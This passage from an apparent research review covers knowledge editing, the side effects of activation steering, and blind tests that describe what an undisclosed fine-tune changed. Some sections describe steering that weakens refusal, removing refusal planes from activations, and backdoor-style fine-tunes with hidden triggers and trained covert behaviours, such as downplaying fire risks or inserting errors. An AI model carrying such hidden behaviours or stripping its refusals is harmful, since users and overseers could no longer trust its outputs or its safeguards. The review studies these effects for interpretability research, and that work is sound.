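Suppose three layers add 0, 5 and 0 to the residual stream, and the model gives the new answer when the total is 8. Tracing correctly picks out the second layer. But adding 3 at any of the layers brings the total to 8, so even a perfect map of where the 5 comes from wouldn't show which layer to edit. (Real layers also respond to what earlier layers have written, so one would expect the place to matter more than it does here. Hase and colleagues find it surprising that so many layers work.)

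The second interpretation fits the results better, because ROME's average rewrite score exceeded 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation between the other layers for tracing to predict. But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Tracing was equally unhelpful for predicting scores on paraphrases and on similar subjects, and the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average across all combinations of task and method, so tracing could have explained much of the rest.

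Under either interpretation, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact, though many interpretability papers have used edits to check this. Successful steering is similarly weak evidence about what a model represents.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) partly supports both groups. It studies models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results both pointed to the last subject token and the early to middle layers. However, the best layers for editing did not exactly match those with the largest tracing effects, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them. They compared averages and did not repeat the fact-by-fact regression. Tracing seems to be a reasonable guide to which token and general range of layers to edit, but a poor guide to the best layer for any particular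 fact.

### Edits that hold for names but not for consequences

Recent editing methods are very reliable by the original measures but do much worse on the consequences of an edit. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested three methods on 100 single edits of facts about popular subjects from RippleEdits. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts at once. AlphaEdit adds the constraint that the weight change must not affect a large sample of other keys. SUIT, the paper's own refinement, limits the key and the new value to directions that matter for the edit.

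| Test (% correct) | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |
| Two-step inference, type I | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Logical generalisation | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Two-step inference, type II | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT's alias score looks like an outlier, since *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured 75.7% for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. The low scores for logical generalisation are easier to trust, because the same paper found 18.6 to 23.7% with four methods on that model.

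These results make more sense if we describe the edit as adding a vector whenever the model processes the name "Prince" than if we describe it as "the model now believes that Carminowe is Prince's sibling". A type I question mentions Prince, so it triggers the edit, and the model has some chance of continuing from the new answer. A type II question mentions only his record company. The model may identify Prince as the founder, but probably too late or in the wrong place for the edited block to receive the matching key. A question about Carminowe's siblings doesn't mention Prince either. The same account explains the poor relation specificity, since a question about Prince's mother also triggers the edit.

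This explanation is an inference from how the methods work, and not all the evidence fits it. In the original RippleEdits experiments on GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on both types of two-step inference. Later papers often can't help resolve the discrepancy. Dong and colleagues, for instance, follow a convention of merging the two types into a single "reasoning" score, which would hide a zero on one of them.

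Cohen and colleagues also compared ROME with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". In LLaMA 7B, the prompt did better by 29 percentage points on average. The model could draw many of the consequences when it had read the fact, but not when an edit had inserted the answer, which suggests that its general reasoning ability is not the main obstacle.

When a ROME edit fails to update a related fact correctly, it often still changes the model's answer about that fact. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures in each of three models. The models gave their old answer in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, they avoided answering or produced something wrong or irrelevant.

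### Why scores from different papers disagree

Cohen and colleagues score an edit only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly. They also drop test questions that depend on facts the model didn't know before the edit. Both choices make sense for testing whether a successful edit spreads. If the model never knew Carminowe's profession, for example, a wrong answer to a question that depends on it doesn't show that the editing method failed.

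The filters can make comparisons between editors misleading, however. Suppose editor A succeeds on 90 of 100 edits and gets a consequence right for 45 of them, while editor B succeeds on 40, probably the easier ones, and gets the consequence right for 28. B scores higher on verified edits, 70% to 50%, even though A scores higher over all 100 requests, 45% to 28%.

The filters also leave different edits and test questions for different models. Of the 2,000 edits based on recent facts, an average of 853 remained for GPT-2, along with 29% of the test questions. For GPT-3, a similar number of edits remained, but 55% of the questions did. The two models' scores are therefore averages over different sets of questions.

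In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead score every requested edit. Their results for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B are very different from those of Park, Kim and Jo.

| AlphaEdit on RippleEdits (% correct) | Park and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | 100 | 62.6 |
| Preservation | 100 | 41.4 |
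| Relation specificity | 59.7 | 55.7 |
| Logical generalisation | 21.0 | 60.5 |

Besides filtering, the two studies differ in how they applied edits. Huang and colleagues made 839 edits in sequence, ten at a time, so damage could build up, whereas Park and colleagues tested single edits. The benchmark also has only about one preservation question for every two edits to popular subjects, so a perfect score on 100 edits may be based on a few dozen questions.

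The higher score for logical generalisation has a different cause. Huang and colleagues gave every method some related facts to edit along with the main one, including facts that should change as a consequence. Dong and colleagues similarly used logical rules to derive consequences and edited those as well, which raised MEMIT's score from 18.6% to 58.7%. A score near 60% therefore doesn't show that the original edit spread, since much of the score presumably comes from editing the consequences directly.

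The scoring method can change which editor looks best, even when the edits and questions are the same. Pohl and colleagues tested editors on four benchmarks with up to three kinds of scoring. Multiple-choice scoring counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one. An answer with a probability of 0.02 passes if the old answer has 0.01, although the model will probably generate neither. Token-by-token scoring requires each token of the answer to be the model's most probable next token, and the third method searches the generated text for the answer.

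On the CounterFact benchmark with GPT-J, MEMIT ranked first of four editors when scored by multiple choice (86.6%), third by generated text (46.2%) and last by token-by-token scoring (31.2%). Locality results also depend on the scoring method. Park and colleagues report that after AlphaEdit made 1,000 edits to Llama 3, 72.7% of answers about similar subjects survived when they compared probabilities, but only 31.0% when they checked what the model wrote.

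Searching generated text for the expected answer creates false positives. Pohl and colleagues describe a prompt asking where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The model wrote about the Italian parliament, then added that he was born in Rome, and the word "Rome" counted as a correct answer. By this method, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on RippleEdits, higher than any edited version, presumably because some questions had answers that were supposed to stay the same. Averaging those questions with ones whose answers should change can give a high score to an editor that does nothing, which is a good reason to report the two separately.

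Huang and colleagues compared five editors on GPT-J. On average, the editors correctly changed 62.5% of the facts they should have changed, but they also made the model lose 64.7% of the facts it should have kept.

### Predicting which other facts will change

The formula for ΔW suggests that an edit should spread to subjects with overlapping keys, whether or not their facts are logically related. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*. Before editing the model, they recorded the residual stream at each fact's last subject token, in the deepest layer that causal tracing had identified. Their CLARE score for a pair of facts is the cosine similarity of the two activations.

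They edited one fact of each pair and measured how much the model's output changed on the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between the score and this change was between 0.70 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in exactly the same order. An earlier measure, from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compares the gradients of the two facts. Its correlation on the same pairs was 0.31 to 0.69, and it takes much more computation.

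These correlations probably overstate how well the score would do on randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues selected 1,000 pairs per model to cover a wide range of movements under one of the editors, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. Their figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. One table gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with the movement in logits, while another, apparently for the same pairs and layer, gives 0.62 to 0.71.

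Still, the approach finds connections that a benchmark built from a knowledge graph would miss. In GPT-J, one cluster of 1,149 closely overlapping facts covered 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. RippleEdits checks only facts within two steps of the edited one, so it would miss most damage of this kind.

The score worked best at or very near the layer chosen by tracing. This doesn't establish that tracing finds where facts are stored, because the editing methods write into roughly the same layers. Overlap at those layers determines how much of the edit another subject receives, so it should predict the spread even if the model stores its facts elsewhere. Baser and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by editing the same facts at a distant layer and checking whether the best layer for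 prediction moves with the edit.

CLARE predicts how much an answer will change after an edit, but it doesn't determine whether the answer should change. Prince and Prince Roger Nelson are the same person, so the two names should overlap, and an edit to one should change the other. Someone therefore has to decide which changes are wanted before counting the unwanted ones.

### Deciding what should change

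For some edits, there is no single correct list of what must change and what must not. Dong and colleagues consider the rule that siblings have the same father. If an edit makes Alice and Bob siblings, then either Alice's father becomes Bob's father too, or Bob's father becomes Alice's. Either change is consistent with the edit, but they can't both happen.

Two of the criteria in RippleEdits conflict when an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues use this case to illustrate relation specificity, saying that the edit should not change who Prince's mother is. But to explain how they generate tests of logical generalisation, they give the rule that a person has the same mother as their sibling. Under that rule, Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's mother. An edited model that named Carminowe's mother as Prince's would fail the relation specificity test but pass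 the logical generalisation test.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that such cases are common, because fact editing faces the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should revise their beliefs. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country. The edit doesn't determine what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Even a simple edit such as "the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street" leaves many possible new addresses.

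Other consequences are a matter of degree. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the species being venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much. The right change also depends on what else the model believes, so two models could reasonably respond differently to the same edit. Edits also normally come without context. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone moved the tower, that it was always there, or that the speaker is mistaken, and each has different consequences for Seattle.

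Tests on unrelated facts are the least controversial part of these benchmarks, because nobody needs a theory of belief revision to see that changing Messi's team should not change the population of Poland. It is harder to say which nearby facts should change, and edits disturb these most often.

Hase and colleagues propose using artificial data to define what an edit should and should not change. They generated sentences about people and places from the Wikidata database but chose how the facts depend on one another, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture, for example, is likely but not certain to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. After editing a person's education, they compared the language model's probability for each occupation with the exact probability from the Bayesian model.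 The two consistently disagreed, so the edits did not carry over correctly to related facts. However, the data contain only ten relations, with dependencies far simpler than those in ordinary text.

A failure on such a test can still have several causes. The editor may not work properly, or the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent. The model may also have no single set of beliefs to edit, if it mostly imitates the different people who wrote its training text. An edit might then change what the model writes in one person's voice but not in another's.

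An explanation of an edit can avoid part of this difficulty by predicting which answers will change before anyone decides which ones should. The explanation of ROME as adding a vector at the subject's name predicts that the answer about Prince's mother may change. Experimenters can test that prediction without deciding what the edited model should answer, but they must decide this before they can call the change a side effect.

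## Surveys of side effects: what else a steering vector changes

A steering vector that makes a model more thorough may also make it wordier, warmer or more willing to admit doubt. Researchers usually look for such changes only after steering, and only on a few hand-picked measures. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered models toward each of about fifty behaviours and recorded what happened to all the others. They count every change outside the steered behaviour as a side effect, welcome or not, so they don't have to decide what ought to change, a decision that makes locality hard to define in fact editing. They also tried to forecast the side effects without steering.

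### Building the cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours in seven groups, from coding and tutoring to emotional support and safety. Examples include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, they computed a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at one middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen, but they measured effects on all 67 behaviours.

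A request to fix a sorting function gives a model little chance to show empathy, so they used varied prompts. The six sets of 16 prompts included vague requests, coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful questions. For each of the 96 prompts, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, all within the range where the text stayed coherent. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

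For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores s at the different strengths α. Its slope is

β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where ᾱ is the average strength. If the score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 as the strength goes from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope is 10. The average slope over all prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix, M_ij, where i is the steered behaviour and j the measured one. To make the entries easier to read, they multiplied each slope by the width of the range of strengths, which gives 0.4 points in this example.

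An average of 96 noisy slopes is rarely exactly zero, so Ong and colleagues ran a t-test on each entry. On Gemma-3-4B they tested 3,432 entries, and about 170 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter cutoff so that false positives should make up no more than about 5% of the entries that pass. They treated entries that didn't pass as zero. When they rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two rankings of the entries had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

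Steering with random vectors at 7.5 times the calibrated strength moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant entry. This control covered just six cells with one random seed, and random vectors usually have little effect on any one score. It is good evidence that the judge doesn't find changes every time someone disturbs the model, but weaker evidence that a side effect is specific to one vector, because many other meaningful vectors might cause the same side effect.

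### One pattern behind many side effects

Between 33 and 50% of the entries were significant, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour on average, but the number varied by vector. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest effect came from the vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

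Much of the matrix follows a single pattern, in which each entry is roughly a product of two numbers:

M_ij ≈ a_i b_j

Here a_i describes how strongly vector i pushes along the pattern, and b_j describes how strongly behaviour j responds. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three models. It runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to short, punchy answers at the other. Steering toward many different behaviours therefore makes the model elaborate either more or less.

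The pattern doesn't seem to arise simply from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. When Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts in unsteered text, the pattern still accounted for 71 to 76% of the variance in the rebuilt matrices. In the judge's scores on unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only about 10% of the variance. So steering seems to move the behaviours together more than ordinary variation between answers does.

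But the pattern predicts individual side effects poorly. In 43 to 50% of the significant entries, most of the effect remains after subtracting the pattern. Effects on safety behaviours follow the pattern only weakly in the Gemma models and more closely in Qwen.

### Why similar vectors can have different side effects

The side effects of steering vectors often aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. A common shortcut is to predict side effects from cosine similarity, assuming that a vector will affect the behaviours whose vectors it resembles. This misses the asymmetry because cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same effect of A on B as of B on A.

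Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. These are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Ong and colleagues split the prompts at random, both halves reproduced both signs for at least 95% of such pairs. Any symmetric measure must get one of the two signs wrong for every opposite-sign pair.

Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects of behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of five variants explained 23%. The best variant differed between models, and identifying it required measuring the matrix first.

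Asymmetry can't fully explain why the best measure they tried reached only 23%. If a quarter of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still get seven out of eight signs right. The antisymmetric part of the matrix, which no symmetric measure can reproduce, makes up 35 to 41% of the matrix's squared size (slightly more without the diagonal), so a perfect symmetric measure would do far better than 23%. Similarity between steering vectors therefore predicts even the symmetric part of the side effects poorly.

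Steering for a harmless aim, such as a particular style of answer, can weaken safety behaviours like refusal. Some developers screen for this by checking that a new vector has a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector. In the three models tested, this similarity had a slightly negative correlation with the measured effect on refusal (−0.11 to −0.22, with intervals that include zero), so a low value is not evidence that a vector will leave refusal intact.

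### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast represents the steered behaviour i by its steering vector v_i and the measured behaviour j by a probe r_j, which predicts the judge's score from the activation four or five layers later. They trained the probes on one to two thousand unsteered answers per model, whereas each matrix used roughly 128,000 steered answers.

The vector and the probe apply to different layers, so something has to connect them. On the same unsteered answers, the researchers fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the layer where steering enters. Multiplying v_i by W gives the change to expect at the later layer, and the probe converts that change into a predicted effect on behaviour j:

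M̂_ij = ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product.

Take a model with two coordinates, and let the vectors for thoroughness and for disclosing uncertainty be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, so the usual shortcut predicts no side effect in either direction. Suppose that

W = [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]]

which means that activations with a larger first coordinate tend to have a larger second coordinate a few layers later. The thoroughness vector becomes (1, 0.5), and the uncertainty vector stays at (0, 1). Let the probe for thoroughness be (1, −0.5) and the probe for disclosing uncertainty (0, 1). Then

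- the effect of thoroughness on disclosing uncertainty is (1, 0.5)·(0, 1) = 0.5
- the effect of disclosing uncertainty on thoroughness is (0, 1)·(1, −0.5) = −0.5.

The forecast can produce opposite signs because the two predictions use different vectors and different probes.

To test it, Ong and colleagues held out one steering vector at a time, ranked the measured behaviours from most suppressed to most amplified, and compared the predicted and actual rankings. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably in unsteered text.

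| Method | What it needs | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine adjusted for the spread of activations | Steering vectors and unsteered text | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | Unsteered text | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Full forecast | Unsteered text | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the real change in activation | Steering the model | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
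| Copying the side effects of the most similar vector | The measured matrix | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast beats the other methods that don't require steering, but it is far from the limit. It orders two measured behaviours correctly 58 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When all 67 behaviours were included, its correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30, and on Gemma-3-4B it did worse than using each behaviour's average response to the other vectors.

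The forecast looks more useful for predicting only whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain cosine reached 66 to 75% on its own strongest predictions, and the difference was within the margin of error. The forecast's clearest advantage in predicting signs is that it also covers behaviours without a working steering vector, for which cosine can't make a prediction.

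The forecast is worse at finding the largest effects. Ong and colleagues used it to pick the five behaviours that each vector would change most. Only 25 to 34% of these were among the strongest tenth of measured effects. Ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors raised this to 42 to 54%, but requires measuring those responses first. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering, and knowing which ones helps more than knowing which vector someone plans to add.

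### Whether the forecast explains the side effects

A successful forecast would meet part of the side-effect standard, because it predicts that other behaviour will change and in which direction, but it may not describe how the change comes about. W compresses several layers into one matrix and doesn't identify any attention head or feed-forward block. It also reflects which activations occur together in ordinary text, which can differ from the effect of changing one of them directly. If upset users cause both a warm tone and short sentences, W may predict that steering toward warmth will shorten the sentences, even if nothing in the network connects the two. Assuming that a vector has the same side effects as the most similar vector gives better predictions than W, but explains even less about how those effects arise.

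One of Ong and colleagues' checks suggests that the forecast's errors come more from the probes than from W. They steered the model, recorded the real change in activation and applied the same probes to that change. The correlations barely improved, and fell slightly in two of the models, so a better W would help little. They then replaced the probes with new directions fitted to the measured side effects of the other vectors. On held-out vectors, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70.

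The later activation therefore contains much of the information needed to predict the side effects, but probes trained on ordinary text don't extract it well. A direction that detects thoroughness in an unaltered model poorly predicts how much steering will change thoroughness. Sadeghi and Becker found the same gap between explaining a state and explaining an intervention when they used probes to steer, except that here the probe fails to measure an intervention's effect.

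Some side effects have an explanation that a forecast from unsteered text would probably miss. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created side effects on purpose by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about made-up characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. The trained model showed neither trait unprompted. But when the researchers steered it toward the rubber-duck style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of answers. The same kind of steering had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

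To check whether the two steering vectors simply overlapped, Hahm and colleagues removed from the rubber-duck vector its component along the vector for discouraging friendships. The steered model still discouraged friendships in up to 60% of answers. Across three characters, the highest rates were 60 to 90% before the removal and 60 to 80% after it. These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, apparently with only ten questions per setting, so the exact rates are unreliable. The comparison with the untrained model is more convincing because the effect never appeared in that model.

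In this case, the side effect exists because the documents paired the two traits. The model never discouraged friendships in its unsteered answers, so a probe for that trait would have had no examples to learn from. The two traits also don't need to appear together in the documents. When one set paired the duck style with discouraging friendships and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, fine-tuning on the duck style alone led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers. Training history can therefore explain a side effect that doesn't appear in the model's ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce it.

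### Shared subspaces

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, propose that side effects arise when behaviours share directions in the residual stream. They represent each behaviour by a plane instead of a single vector. To find it, they collect differences between activations on matched prompts and take the two directions along which these differences vary most. If B and B′ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such planes, their overlap is

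‖BᵀB′‖² / 2

where the double bars mean adding up the squares of all entries before dividing by 2. Identical planes have an overlap of 1. Planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5.

Their main experiment covers five categories of request that a model might refuse, such as harmful, sexual or copyright-infringing ones. They removed one category's plane from the activations and measured the change in log-odds between the answers "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" for every category. In Llama-3-8B, removing a plane changed the log-odds by an average of 4.06 for its own category and 3.71 for the others. Removing a random plane had an effect about 300 times smaller.

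Overlap showed which categories could affect one another but didn't reliably predict how strongly. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest effects also required the removed plane to lie close to the directions most related to the choice between refusing and complying. This could explain asymmetric effects between categories, since one category's plane may lie closer to those directions than another's.

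The account is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. All five categories share the same decision, so an intervention that disturbs refusal in one would probably disturb it in the others. The researchers also removed the directions related to that decision before calculating overlap, but left them in the planes they used for the interventions. Much of the collateral effect may therefore come from damage to a common refusal mechanism. A separate test, which split overlapping planes into shared and private parts, gives better evidence for the account. Removing the shared part changed both categories, while removing a private part often affected one category more.

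The results also vary between models. The correlation between overlap and effect size was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. In one analysis of larger models, planes further from the decision had stronger effects in several cases, contrary to the main finding.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the size of a side effect largely to the behaviour being intervened on, whereas Ong and colleagues found that the measured behaviour explained 34 to 49% of the variance in effect size and the steered behaviour only 5 to 15%. Differences in method could account for some of this disagreement. Ong and colleagues set a separate strength range for each vector and pushed disruptive vectors less far, which narrows the differences between vectors. Sharma and colleagues removed whole planes without this adjustment.

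### When the average hides the individual answers

Each entry in the cross-effect matrix is an average, and steering can work on average while failing on many inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions. One set measures short-sightedness, for instance by offering the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, they calculated how much a mean-difference vector raised the logit of the intended answer relative to the other one. The average effect was positive, but the vector pushed the model toward the other answer on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50% across sets.

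Steering vectors tended to be more reliable when the differences between paired activations in the training data pointed in similar directions. If half of the differences are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), their mean, the steering vector, is (1, 0). It has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each difference, so it fits no pair well. Vectors also tended to be more reliable when the two groups of activations separated more cleanly along the vector. Both findings are correlations across 36 sets in one model, but they suggest that steering is unreliable when no single direction represents the behaviour.

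Better prompts for building the vectors didn't solve the problem. In a longer account, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that 29 to 43% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the kind. Vectors from different kinds of prompt tended to work well on the same sets of questions. On individual questions, though, their effects agreed much less and sometimes had a negative correlation. Two vectors with the same average effect may thus help on different questions. (Vectors that differ only by a direction in the null space of every prompt would agree on each question.)

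In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), standard steering strengths had little effect on about a quarter of prompts. Extreme strengths affected nearly all of them, but often made the answers incoherent or off-topic.

Side effects probably also vary between inputs. An average increase of 0.2 points could mean 0.2 on every kind of prompt, or 1.2 on one of the six kinds and nothing on the rest. Ong and colleagues' data can't distinguish these cases well. When they subtracted each pair's average effect on Gemma-3-4B and compared what remained for each kind of prompt, the results from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.28. The matrix is therefore much better evidence about typical side effects than about side effects in a particular kind of conversation, such as one with an upset customer.

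An average can also misrepresent what steering achieved. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In pretrained models, the steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. A hypothetical model might give 50% stereotyped, 30% unstereotyped and 20% unrelated answers. If steering turns 15 points of the unrelated answers into unstereotyped ones, the unstereotyped share rises to 45% while the stereotyped share stays at 50%. Raedler, Li and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning pushes activations toward similar directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours.

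### The list of behaviours and the judge

The share of significant pairs depends on which behaviours researchers choose to measure. Many of the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured concern how much the model elaborates, such as thoroughness, examples, initiative and follow-up advice. A list with fewer of these would probably give a weaker main pattern, even though the judge's scores on unsteered text suggest that they aren't just different names for the same thing. None of the 67 covers factual or arithmetic accuracy, so a vector that damaged either could look harmless.

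Other surveys use different lists of side effects. *SteeringControl* (2025) separates the primary behaviours that someone steers, such as hallucination, from secondary ones that may change as a result. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) checks whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, refusal of harmful requests and safety under adversarial prompts. A vector could do well on one list and badly on another, so a claim of "few side effects" is hard to interpret without knowing which list was used.

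The judge matters at least as much. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with Gemma-4-31B on a subset of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a person was much weaker. Without seeing the judge's scores, one of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation with the judge's scores reached the required 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. Initiative and example generation, which appear in several of the strongest side effects, fell short of 0.70.

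Twenty answers per behaviour and a single rater are too few to show that the judge is wrong about the other eleven behaviours. The forecast can't show whether the judge is right either, because its probes learned from the same judge that scored the steered answers. If that judge mistakes a confident tone for initiative, the probes will learn the same mistake, and the forecast may correctly predict the judge's scores even where a human reader would describe the side effect differently.

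## Blind tests: describing what an undisclosed fine-tune changed

A description of an intervention is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In a blind test, researchers know the answer because they choose a change and fine-tune a model to make it. They give the method they are testing the original and fine-tuned models but not the training data, then score its description of the change against what they trained.

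*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) defines the task as answering a plain-language question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. Although unknown differences are hard to find, researchers can easily make pairs of models with known differences, and so produce thousands of test cases.

One of their fine-tunes makes a model refer to the NBA, the American basketball league, but only if the user's message begins with "Your SEP code is 432". A description of this fine-tune could cover any of the following:

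- the training topic, which is the NBA
- the behaviour, which is to bring up the NBA after that code and answer normally otherwise
- the mechanism, meaning the parts that detect the code and how they lead to basketball
- the side effects, such as a change in how often the model refuses requests.

Someone who knew only the topic would expect basketball in every answer and be wrong about nearly every message. A high score on a blind test therefore means little unless we know which of these the test scored.

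### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Goel and colleagues call their method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They train a second LoRA adapter, A, which they attach to a fine-tuned model so that it answers a question about its own fine-tuning. The training examples consist of a fine-tuned model Mᵢ, a question qᵢ and the right answer yᵢ. Training minimises

L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ with A attached)

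which makes the right answers as probable as possible. Only A changes during training, and the same A has to work for every fine-tune. The question is also always the same within an experiment ("What topic were you trained on?"). Nothing but the fine-tune differs between examples, so A can do well on new ones only by drawing on the fine-tune itself.

For the main test, the researchers made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own topic and a three-digit code that triggers it. They trained A on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, including two kinds of trigger absent from A's training. In the baselines, another language model guesses the topic from the fine-tuned model's replies to questions that don't include the trigger.

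| Method | Code | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Asking 20 varied questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

When the researchers put the trigger in front of the 20 questions, questioning did about as well as DIT. DIT's advantage is that it doesn't require knowing the trigger. It also transferred well from rank-1 adapters to higher-rank adapters. On fully fine-tuned models, it still did well for Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse for Qwen3-4B.

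DIT adapters did not transfer between kinds of question. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 news stories that expanded on a single headline, without showing it the headline. A DIT adapter trained on this task recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22 in Qwen3-4B. But the adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, and the one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than asking the model directly. Another language model had converted the answers to the right format, so the format can't explain the failure. Each adapter seems to have learned to extract one kind of fact, which Goel and colleagues attribute to small and uniform training sets.

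DIT also failed to find the triggers. The researchers trained it to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. They suggest that triggers are harder to name because this requires running the model's trigger detector backwards, while naming a topic only requires setting off some version of the hidden behaviour. The problem is a bit like finding the password in a program that stores it in scrambled form and prints "yes" if someone types it correctly. Anyone who reads the program can see that it may print "yes", but they can't easily work out the password.

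If that's right, the good results with unfamiliar triggers are less surprising, because an adapter that bypasses the trigger doesn't depend on what the trigger is. Goel and colleagues don't know whether DIT relies mainly on the weights or on the activations those weights produce.

W2T, a method from March 2026, classifies adapters from their weights alone, without running the model. Any such classifier must account for the many pairs of matrices A and B that give the same weight change. It is also limited to kinds of fine-tune that someone has defined in advance.

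### Introspection adapters and hidden behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended DIT to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and to more varied behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. It also added a second training stage that teaches the adapter to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

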